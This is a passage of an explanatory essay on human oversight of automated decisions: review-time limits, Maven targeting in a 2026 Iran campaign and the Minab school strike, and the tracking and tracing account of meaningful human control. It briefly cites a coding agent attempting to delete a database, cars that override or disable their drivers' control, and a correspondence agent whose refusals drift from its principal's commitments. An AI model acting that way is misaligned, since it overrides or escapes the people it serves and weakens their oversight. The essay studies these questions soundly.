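At 28 kilometres, it is less clear whether a person could be placed in the loop. A single fast missile leaves 27 seconds, which is longer than Israeli officers reportedly spent on each person marked by Lavender. This doesn't show that 27 seconds is enough, but it does mean that not every missile at every distance is too fast for humans.

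If four sailors each handled one missile, each would have the full window for a single missile, though they would have to avoid getting in each other's way. Adding more sailors could not lengthen that window. When there are many more missiles, one person has little time for each even with an early warning. The US Navy's Aegis system can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, according to Davidovic. If 100 slow missiles came over the horizon together, one person would have 0.9 seconds for each.

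### Too many decisions for the staff

When each decision could wait for a review but there are too many of them, the loop has a volume limit. Staff can keep up only if:

arrivals per hour × hours per review ≤ reviewers on duty × share of their time they can spend reviewing

If the left-hand side is larger, the backlog grows until someone hires more reviewers, cuts the number of decisions or shortens the reviews. Shortening the reviews is the cheapest option and the least visible from outside. The formula uses averages, so staff who can cope with an average hour may still fall behind when many decisions arrive at once.

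A related formula estimates how many machines one operator can supervise, which engineers call "fan-out". The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood proposed it in 2004, and later work often writes it as:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise ten drones. While the operator deals with one, the other nine keep flying by themselves. Cummings and a colleague later included the time that machines spend waiting for a busy operator in the calculation, which lowers the number of machines one person can supervise.

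Fan-out measures an operator's capacity, not how well they judge. Suppose a drone searches for ten minutes after each approval before it proposes another target. An operator who spends 20 minutes on each target has a fan-out of 1.5, so they can supervise one drone. An operator who spends 20 seconds has a fan-out of 31. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that one person can supervise 31 armed drones, but nobody could tell from that figure whether a better screen or careless approval made this possible.

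### A thousand targets in one day

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, according to Defense One (2026), which drew on fact sheets and statements from US military units. They used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as ten times the pace possible before Maven.

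Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Computer vision marks possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

Fourteen reviewers on duty at all times could have reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, if each review took 20 minutes and the strikes were spread evenly over 24 hours. Neither assumption comes from the military, which has not published its review times. Targets would arrive at about 42 an hour, and the reviews would take about 333 person-hours. At 20 seconds each, the reviews would take less than six person-hours, and a single reviewer would be idle for three quarters of the day.

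A more realistic calculation requires more people, but the number is still feasible. If reviewers can spend only three quarters of their time reviewing, 19 must be on duty at a time, or 57 across three shifts. Uneven arrivals raise the number further. If half the targets came in the first two hours, those hours would need more than 110 reviewers.

CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US army corps using Maven matched the targeting performance of a celebrated cell from the Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, and the earlier cell had more than 2,000. It isn't known how many people did this work for the Iran campaign, but 20 people who spent an eight-hour shift only on review would have under ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets. A military that thinks this is too little could add reviewers with a small fraction of the staff that Maven saved.

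The reviews also did not have to fit into one day. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets, as quoted in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Two people working full time for a month could do roughly 333 hours of review. Reviewing in advance would not help with targets discovered that day, or with a last check for civilians just before a strike. But for a building already on the list, there was far more than 20 minutes to decide.

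The first day was also unusually busy. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. At 20 minutes per target, five reviewers on duty could keep up with that average. The workload may grow, however, since an unnamed official cited by CSIS said large language models speed up targeting by another factor of five. At 5,000 targets a day, the same review would need 70 people on duty.

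Whether humans can keep up with Maven therefore depends partly on how many reviewers an organisation chooses to employ. An organisation that buys a machine to do the work of 2,000 people could rehire some of them as reviewers, but it has little wish to do so.

### The school at Minab

One of the sites hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's CNN report from the summer of 2026, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

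The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated target data. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

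The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images showed walls and separate entrances now divided the school from the base. A playground and sports markings had also appeared years before the attack, but the main military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The legal analyst Orenstein (2026) also attributes the error to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency in *When Intelligence Fails*.

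The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

Cohen reports that alerts in critical databases also warned commanders more generally that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

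Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blame the analysts who compiled the target lists. They think the compound was a target chosen in advance, which people would have checked again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.
- The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.
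- Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the site joined an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause. He considers AI's role unclear.
- Bloomberg's later account, as Chennamkulath summarises it, says that the Pentagon inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines.

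These accounts agree about the old data, but they do not establish that Maven singled out the school or that people working without Maven would have spared it. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

Minab is a poor example of a latency limit, because the school could not move and had been separate from the base for years. More review time alone would not have been enough, since the database entry identified the site as military no matter how long a reviewer studied it. Five minutes with a recent photograph might have shown the reviewer the playground. Speed does seem to have contributed, if Cohen's sources are right, because commanders could have stopped to check the old intelligence and decided not to.

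Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

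These changes address the part of the failure that extra staff would not have fixed. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so errors remain there until a person fixes them. More flags will not help if commanders bypass them, as they reportedly did with the earlier alerts.

Reviewers can learn from a strike afterwards without slowing the next one. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that no one would check the answer afterwards. Cohen's sources said that by early July the military had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could help commanders who were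 still launching strikes.

### Whether one judgment can cover many decisions

Davidovic disputes the argument's assumption that a person has to judge each decision separately. She imagines an operator who attacks someone because that person is in enemy territory, wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. She then imagines a defence system that attacks anyone who fits the same description. If the information is equally good in both cases, she sees no significant moral difference between choosing one person to attack and choosing a description of whom to attack.

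If she is right, a commander could control a very fast system by making a single judgment in advance. The commander of an Aegis ship already does something like this, choosing how much autonomy the system has for each kind of threat and requiring human approval for some but not others.

Davidovic's argument for judgment in advance depends heavily on having information as good as a person would have when judging each target. A person who looks at an individual target may notice something the description leaves out, such as a white flag, and the description may become outdated. Commanders could reasonably approve strikes on "Revolutionary Guard facilities" and still destroy a school if it was wrongly labelled as one. Davidovic would count such errors as evidence about which method works better, and she accepts that there should be a human where human confirmation makes a system safer. Her argument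 therefore supports judgment in advance only where conditions are stable and the description is reliable.

### How quickly people can judge

With training, soldiers can recognise a combatant in a fraction of a second, but some questions take longer however well they train. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. The policy adviser has no fixed rule to apply and may have to think about how the strike would affect an ally or a future peace settlement.

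People can also make bad decisions even when they decide in time. In 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One person on the radar aircraft supporting the pilots had given the helicopters permission to enter, but the controller talking to the pilots didn't know this. Cummings cites one investigation that found 130 human errors behind the accident. O'Connor recalls that the overwhelmed crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, with no AI involved.

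These disasters support the argument from speed by showing that a person under time pressure may add little protection. But they don't show that a machine with the same information would have done better, and the pilots over Iraq lacked the one fact that mattered. Cummings herself thought in 2019 that computer vision was too unreliable to identify moving targets without human control.

Davidovic also warns that having plenty of time does not guarantee control. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the screen or the training. She imagines operators who hesitate whenever a legitimate target is beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading image, and the operators start to approve the target. This makes the tested system more accurate, but the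 operators now agree partly because the developers designed the screen to make them agree, and they might miss a real school bus later.

### Who chooses the speed

A defender cannot control a missile's speed, but many decision windows are shorter than they need to be because of the buyer's choices. A navy can gain time by placing sensors further from the ship. Cigna could have given its doctors more time. In Iran, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings so they could supply targets quickly at the start of a war whose timing the United States and Israel chose.

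Military leaders reply that how quickly they must act depends partly on their opponents. In March 2026, Admiral Cooper said that AI tools let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If one side can find a missile launcher and hit it within minutes, the other has a reason to move or fire its launchers sooner. Each side then leaves the other less time to decide, and neither can safely slow down alone. An agreement could in theory slow both sides, but it would be hard to check how long an enemy officer spends on each target.

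The reply works for ship defence and some moving targets but is weaker for a list of buildings. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory, and that the war in Iran had not borne out their theory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. The war might have gone worse at a slower pace, but its course gives little support to the idea that striking fixed targets more slowly would have defeated the campaign's purpose.

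The law of war also limits when haste is an excuse. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out not to be. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published two weeks after the Minab strike, treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. More checks are feasible in two months than in two seconds, so a commander who shortens the available time unnecessarily cannot easily use lack of time as a defence.

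### Stopping what nobody could approve

A person who cannot approve each shot may still be able to stop the system. Vetoing requires a judgment only when something goes wrong, rather than for every decision, so a human on the loop can supervise a much faster system than a human in the loop.

A person has no more time to veto the first shot than to approve it, which may be only two seconds if the target is a fast missile. But a veto can cover many shots, and the crew may have a reason to use it long before any target appears. If a ship's crew learns that a friendly helicopter will arrive in ten minutes, they have ten minutes to switch off the gun's automatic mode. If the gun fires at the wrong object, they can still prevent the next burst.

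This kind of control works only if the warning reaches the right person, which did not happen over Iraq in 1994. It also works better against faults that repeat or develop slowly than against a single mistake that cannot be undone. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not secure control over AI-assisted targeting, because the time to intervene is shrinking. A veto is subject to the same time pressure if it has to come between the recommendation and the strike, but less so if a commander can suspend a whole category of targets as soon as there are doubts about the data.

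### Doing without the system

The argument leaves two options, giving up the system or moving human judgment elsewhere, and those who make the argument often pass over the first. Davidovic, however, suggests that there may be uses of AI that people should reject, such as killer robots that rely on facial recognition, and she worries that the promise of human control distracts from that possibility.

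The consequences of giving up a system vary. A ship without an automatic gun may lose its crew to a missile that the gun could have stopped. A military without a system that proposes 1,000 targets a day would have to strike fewer targets or employ more people to find them.

A supplier can also refuse, though the effect may be small. Anthropic's Claude was the language model in Maven. CSIS reports that the company refused a Pentagon demand to remove contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. A government that decides to do without a type of weapon has a more lasting effect on its own forces, but it still has to consider what its enemies will do.

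### Which loops the argument covers

The argument holds for close-in defence against fast missiles. The missile's speed leaves too little time for anyone to review a shot, and slowing the gun would leave the ship undefended. The argument also holds for a car's airbag, which has to start inflating within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. Few people would want to approve that decision, because the right response is nearly always the same and engineers can test it beforehand. Automatic guns are harder to accept because they can kill someone who is not attacking.

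The argument that a loop is too fast for a person fails for decisions about buildings on a target list, insurance claims or a coding agent's attempt to delete a database, because these can usually wait for someone to review them. An organisation may have good reasons to review them quickly or leave some to the machine, but it should justify that choice on grounds of cost or accuracy.

Other cases remain contested. In automated trading, programs compete to reach an exchange first, within a tiny fraction of a second. A single firm that required human approval of every order could not compete, but an exchange or regulator could slow all the firms down. Davidovic points out that hundreds of drones in a swarm may share information and change their behaviour in real time, so a person might not understand a plan even with several minutes to approve it.

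Mobile military targets are the hardest to classify because the time available to strike them varies so much. The crew of a mobile missile launcher may leave within a few minutes or stay hidden in the same place for a week. The argument from speed applies only in the first case, and a commander may not know in advance which case they face.

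## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can control a decision without being there and able to change it. On their 2018 account, a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to human moral reasons and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. A ship's gun that has to fire within two seconds could therefore be under human control, even though nobody has time to approve the shot. The responsible person may be far away when the gun fires, and may have made their last decision about it months before.

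### Guidance control

The account adapts a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They asked what kind of control people need over their everyday actions in order to be responsible for them, and called it "guidance control". Every action comes from some mechanism, such as careful thought, habit or a phobia. A person has guidance control over the action if the mechanism meets two conditions:

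- The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Given a strong reason to act or not to act, it can recognise the reason and move the person accordingly, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
- The mechanism is the person's own. They have taken responsibility for it, which means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it, and they have good evidence for believing so.

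Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise that they ought to go out, but still be unable to leave the house. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the mechanism behind their decisions isn't their own. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on a random process.

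Responsiveness concerns what the mechanism behind a person's action would do in other circumstances, but the person doesn't need the power to bring those circumstances about. A smoke alarm is sensitive to smoke even on a day when there isn't any. Likewise, the mechanism can be responsive to reasons even if earlier causes fully settled what the person would do today.

This makes the theory a form of compatibilism, the view that responsibility does not require freedom from causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on it because of what its rivals imply about machines. Libertarians about free will think responsible action requires a special human power to escape the influence of causes. Machines lack that power, so a libertarian may conclude that responsibility disappears whenever a person hands a decision to one. Sceptics about free will think nobody is ever responsible for anything, so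 nobody would be any more responsible for an airstrike than for an earthquake. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume asks only that an action come from the person's own desires and not from outside force. That is too weak, because someone with a severe mental disorder can also act from their own desires.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on Fischer and Ravizza's theory because it makes control depend on how a mechanism works, and a mechanism can include a machine. They take no side in the wider debate about free will, and other theories were available. A libertarian, for example, could say that a commander freely chose to switch a weapon on and is responsible for what follows. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with the workings of a single mind, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to everything a decision passes through, including sensors, software,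 operators and procedures. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

### Tracking

Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many people and devices stand between a human being and the final effect. It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a weapon must be able to detect children to act on a commander's wish to spare them.

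Being responsive means more than getting the right result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Roger Federer reach match point in the Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. This year's match later resumes and he wins again. The fan's belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed it even if Federer had lost this year.

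Nozick therefore asks what a person would believe if things were otherwise. For a method of finding out whether there are children at a target, the test has two parts:

- If there were no children at the target, the method would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the method would report them.

A method that passes this test tracks the facts, but the weapon must also track the commander's reasons. If the presence of children gives the commander a reason to call off the attack, the attack must stop. No real sensor passes such a test in every possible situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers will have to set a threshold for reliability, which will depend on the use. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond to more signs of distress than one in a shop.

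Their main illustration is an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies. It labels new photographs without a mistake, but it does so by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not.

| Photograph | Correct label | Label from a snow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |
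| Husky in snow | Husky | Wolf |
| Wolf on grass | Wolf | Husky |

The classifier gets a perfect score if the test contains only wolves in snow and huskies on grass. To track wolves, it would have to tell them from huskies against any background. The target database behind the Minab strike had a similar fault, because its entry for the building stayed the same after the building became a school.

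The system being tested includes its surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists fails on an ordinary street but might pass on a road with a separate lane for automated vehicles, where it never meets a cyclist. Engineers can therefore improve tracking by building a better car or a simpler road.

### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too drunk to respond to reasons. People still hold the driver responsible because, while sober, the driver chose to drink knowing they would drive later. Philosophers call this tracing. If a stranger had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility for the crash would trace back to the stranger instead.

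With the drunk driver, the earlier choice and the later failure belong to one person. An autonomous system has many people behind it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system who meets both parts of the condition:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
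- They realise, or could realise, that other people may justifiably blame or praise them for the system's effects, given their own part in it.

An aircraft accident can be traced to any of several people. A collision avoidance system can steer an aircraft out of danger faster than its pilot could. Before relying on it, the pilot ought to check, or have someone check, that it will let them do what they may need to do. A pilot who skips the check and then finds that the system won't let them avoid a collision is responsible because of that earlier failure. But pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot made every reasonable check and a designer had misunderstood the system, the accident traces to the designer. Designers also have a duty to build systems that pilots can check without undue difficulty.

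Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that some people are always able and motivated to prevent harm, not just to supply someone to blame. Their wording doesn't quite guarantee this. An engineer who could have read the safety report but never opened it was still "in a position to understand" the system, so the condition might be met even if nobody understood the danger.

### Two commanders

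Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the account to two hard cases. In one, a commander seeking a military advantage uses a weapon that she knows cannot comply with the law of war. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control. It does what she wants and responds to the features of the battlefield that she cares about, so it tracks her reasons. She understands its limits and can expect others to blame her, so the attack also traces back to her.

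The war crime should count as a success for human control, odd as that may seem, because implying that the commander's weapon was out of control would give her an excuse. Control is necessary for a system to behave well but does not guarantee it. The case does strain the wording of the tracking condition, which requires a response to the relevant *moral* reasons. The commander's wish to gain an advantage, however many civilians die, is hardly a moral reason.

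In the other case, nobody means any harm. The programmers of a weapon know exactly what it cannot do, but they don't feel responsible for how armies use it, because they assume commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon, because they have had too little training or experience with it. No single person both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so it fails the tracing condition, and the result may be a responsibility gap.

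To repair this, commanders need to learn what the weapon cannot do. A new regulation making them responsible would not repair it, since they already accept responsibility. They could have a lot to learn. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could take it over.

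For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that commanders control an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. They accept that nobody has to be present at the moment of attack. Wood (2025) also defends this position, though others dispute it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that following a procedure gives a commander the understanding that tracing requires. In 2018 they thought that a robot choosing its own targets in a complex environment would also fail the tracking condition, because it could not distinguish civilians who had joined the fighting from those who had not.

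### The button-presser and the absent designer

The operator who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on is present at every shot. If the target were a school bus instead of a tank, the bulb would still come on and the operator would still press the button. The operator tracks the bulb as the classifier tracks snow. The operator also has no idea what the weapon can do, so an attack on the bus could not trace back to their understanding of the weapon.

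However, the two conditions apply to the whole system, so someone other than the operator may meet them. If the circuit behind the bulb reliably distinguishes tanks from buses, and the engineer who built it understands its limits and accepts responsibility for them, the weapon could be under meaningful human control. The operator would contribute nothing to that control, and the army could connect the circuit directly to the weapon instead.

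Suppose a ship's gun fires at a missile while its designer is asleep on shore. She programmed it to hold fire if an approaching object sends a friendly signal or flies as slowly as a helicopter, because she and the navy want to protect friendly aircraft. If a helicopter had been approaching instead, the gun would not have fired. She has tested this, knows which objects the gun confuses, and expects to answer for its mistakes. The gun meets both conditions even though she has never seen the ship.

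Her control lasts only as long as conditions at sea resemble the ones she planned for. If the navy buys a faster helicopter with a different signal, the gun may stop tracking her reasons even though no one has changed it. She may also retire. The tracing condition allows the responsible person to belong to the system's "design history", as a retired engineer does, but she can no longer prevent anything. For tracing to serve the purpose that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give for it, someone still at work would have to take over her knowledge and responsibility.

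### Whose reasons count

A self-driving car may face conflicting demands from its passenger, its manufacturer, other road users and the law. The 2018 account does not settle in general whose reasons a system should track. In 2019 the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed arranging reasons on a scale by how close they are to the action. A proximal reason is immediate and narrow, such as the intention to brake now. A distal reason is more remote and general, such as a plan to get home safely or a traffic law.

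*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) restates a simple rule they also suggested for a car, which is that it acts on a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive home herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction in the road, the car takes over, because her driving now conflicts with her plan to arrive safely. An ordinary car would have followed her inputs and crashed. On this account, the car that overrules Lucy is under more meaningful human control than one that obeys her, because it responds to the reason she cares about more.

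In a companion story, John passes the same accident and doesn't feel like stopping. His car pulls over anyway, disables the steering wheel and tells him to get out and help, because the law requires it of drivers. The car tracks society's reasons rather than John's, so a system can be under human control without being under its user's control.

The scale helps an engineer list the reasons that bear on a system and the people who hold them, but it doesn't show which reasons matter most. Under the simple rule, a driver's wish to stop and photograph a sunset would be overridden by their earlier plan to be home by six. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered the rule only as an illustration, and said that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

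An AI agent that takes many small actions has a harder time following distal reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined agent that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. Over a week it declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students. The head of the group would never have agreed to that, because she is committed to mentoring them. Checking one refusal at a time would not reveal the problem. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down the commitments the agent has to respect, inspect its behaviour over longer periods and revise what she wrote.

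### Good reasons and actual motives

In 2022 the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act. A normative reason is something that really counts in favour of acting, whether or not the person cares about it. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

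Veluwenkamp argued that systems must track normative reasons, because guidance control requires responding to them. People with a severe drug addiction act on motivating reasons, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. A machine that carried out its user's cravings would not give the user control either.

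Veluwenkamp's reading changes the conclusion about the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. The weapon responds to the reasons she acts on, but not to her strong reason to spare civilians. It therefore fails the tracking condition and isn't under meaningful human control, although she is plainly responsible for the attack. Anyone who accepts this reading needs another explanation of her responsibility.

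He found a related problem with using tracking to identify who is responsible. Some supporters of the account had suggested that the responsible person is the one whose reasons the system follows. But on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If braking would save a child, the passenger, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to want the car to brake. A car that brakes tracks all their reasons, so tracking cannot single out any of them.

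Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people because of their roles. The head of the research group, unlike a journalist writing to her, has a reason to make time for her students. Even if that reason rests on a principle that applies to everyone, she has it because of her job, so an agent that respects it is tracking *her* reasons. They accept that this reply works only where someone holds such a role.

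The reply works for the research group, but it is less helpful with a car that hundreds of engineers built together, or with a duty that everyone has, such as not running over children. Veluwenkamp preferred to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons. On this view, the commander is responsible for the attack because it traces back to her, even though her weapon does not respond to good reasons.

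Kozlovski doubts that a system should always put good reasons ahead of what its user wants. He imagines a gambler who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to bet his child's college fund. The gambler has excellent reasons not to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. But if the car were told to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, refusing would seem right. A car that tracked only normative reasons would treat the two requests alike.

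### Requirements an engineer can check

One way to separate the casino from the flower bed is to limit which reasons the car considers at all. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose such a limit as part of a set of four properties that engineers could design for:

- *Moral limits.* Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself, which they call its operational design domain. A moral operational design domain adds what the system ought and ought not to do. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
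- *Compatible pictures of the situation.* The people and the machine need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. It is dangerous if a driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software assumes the driver is.
- *Ability and authority to match responsibility.* Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- *Links between human decisions and machine actions.* People who make morally important decisions about the system know that they are responsible for them. From any outcome, an investigator can also find the human decisions that led to it.

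Kozlovski shows how a moral domain could handle the gambler's case. It could include one rule against leaving the road except in an emergency and another against judging passengers' destinations. The car would then avoid the flower bed and drive to the casino. The people who write the domain would be making the moral decision, which is better than leaving it to the car, provided they know they are making it.

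The property about authority is an ordering that comes from earlier research on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The three have no common unit, so an engineer cannot put numbers into the formula, but can still use it to find a mismatch. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of software that scores job applicants from video interviews. A manager has the final say on whom to hire but only approves the software's recommendations. If the software doesn't explain its scores, the manager's authority exceeds their ability to judge. The company can give the manager more information or stop treating the approval as a decision.

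The links let an outsider inspect tracing, because they require the organisation to record who decided what. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this demands more than the original condition. In the case of the weapon whose programmers felt no responsibility for it, a complete record would lead investigators from a mistaken attack to the programmers' decisions. The weapon would still fail, because the programmers did not know they were answerable for those decisions.

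The moral limits are much harder to check. An engineer can test whether a geofence keeps a drone out of a town, but there is no such clear boundary between a fair assessment of an applicant and an unfair one. People disagree about what counts as fair, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees about a system's results may not hold in real use. They conclude that there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether a system stays within its moral domain. People have to judge it in context, and may decide that the system shouldn't be used there at all.

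Later researchers have tried to measure control. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a "cascade" model for self-driving cars that he developed with colleagues. It estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and combines the results into a score for tracing. Calvert and his colleagues also extended the scale of proximal and distal reasons to include the vehicle and its surroundings. Calvert found the existing frameworks too specific to weapons or cars to transfer easily to other fields, and proposed general principles instead.

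A score for tracing measures whether people are in a position to control the car, not whether the car responds to the right things. To measure that, engineers would need a test like the photograph of a husky in snow, in which they change one fact at a time and see whether the output changes when it should. With the hiring software, they might alter an applicant's accent, which shouldn't matter for most jobs, and then the applicant's answers, which should. Someone still has to decide which differences ought to matter.

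Scoring control also requires that it come in degrees, whereas the 2018 account sets conditions that a system either meets or fails. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies tracking and tracing to scientists who use machine learning, treats control as a continuum. This seems more realistic, since sensors vary in reliability and people vary in how well they understand systems. But a regulator still has to decide whether a car that scores 0.7 is under enough control.

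### Reasons that leave the choice open

The relevant reasons may not settle what to do, even for someone who knows them all. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common. One of his examples, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. There may be good reasons for each career without either being better or the two being exactly equal.

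The usual way to identify such a case is the small improvement test, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) mentions in discussing AI agents with several goals. Suppose the salary in law goes up by a hundred dollars a year. If the careers had been exactly equal, the raise would make law the better choice. But most people would find the choice as hard as before, so the careers were not equal. A minority of philosophers think there is always a correct ranking and people just don't know it.

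Kozlovski's military example is an officer who has to respond to a mutiny by soldiers who have not been paid and live in poor conditions. The officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and has to weigh justice against speed, and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd for a programmer to give each consideration a number and have software calculate the best response. More information or computing power would not help, because there may be several acceptable responses and no best one.

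He argues that the earlier repairs leave this problem unsolved. Normative reasons can favour both options, and so can the reasons inside a moral domain. He also objects that the scale of proximal and distal reasons would need a common unit of value, which may not exist. This last objection goes too far, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio meant the scale only to put reasons in order, which doesn't require a unit. But the order shows how remote a reason is, not how much it weighs. Justice and reconciliation are both very general aims, so the scale doesn't help the officer choose between them.

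Software that advised the officer could still track the reasons to the extent that they settle what to do. It could rule out clearly wrong responses, such as executing soldiers who took no part in the mutiny, and it could change its advice if the facts changed. But something must then select one of the remaining options, and the reasons don't explain that selection.

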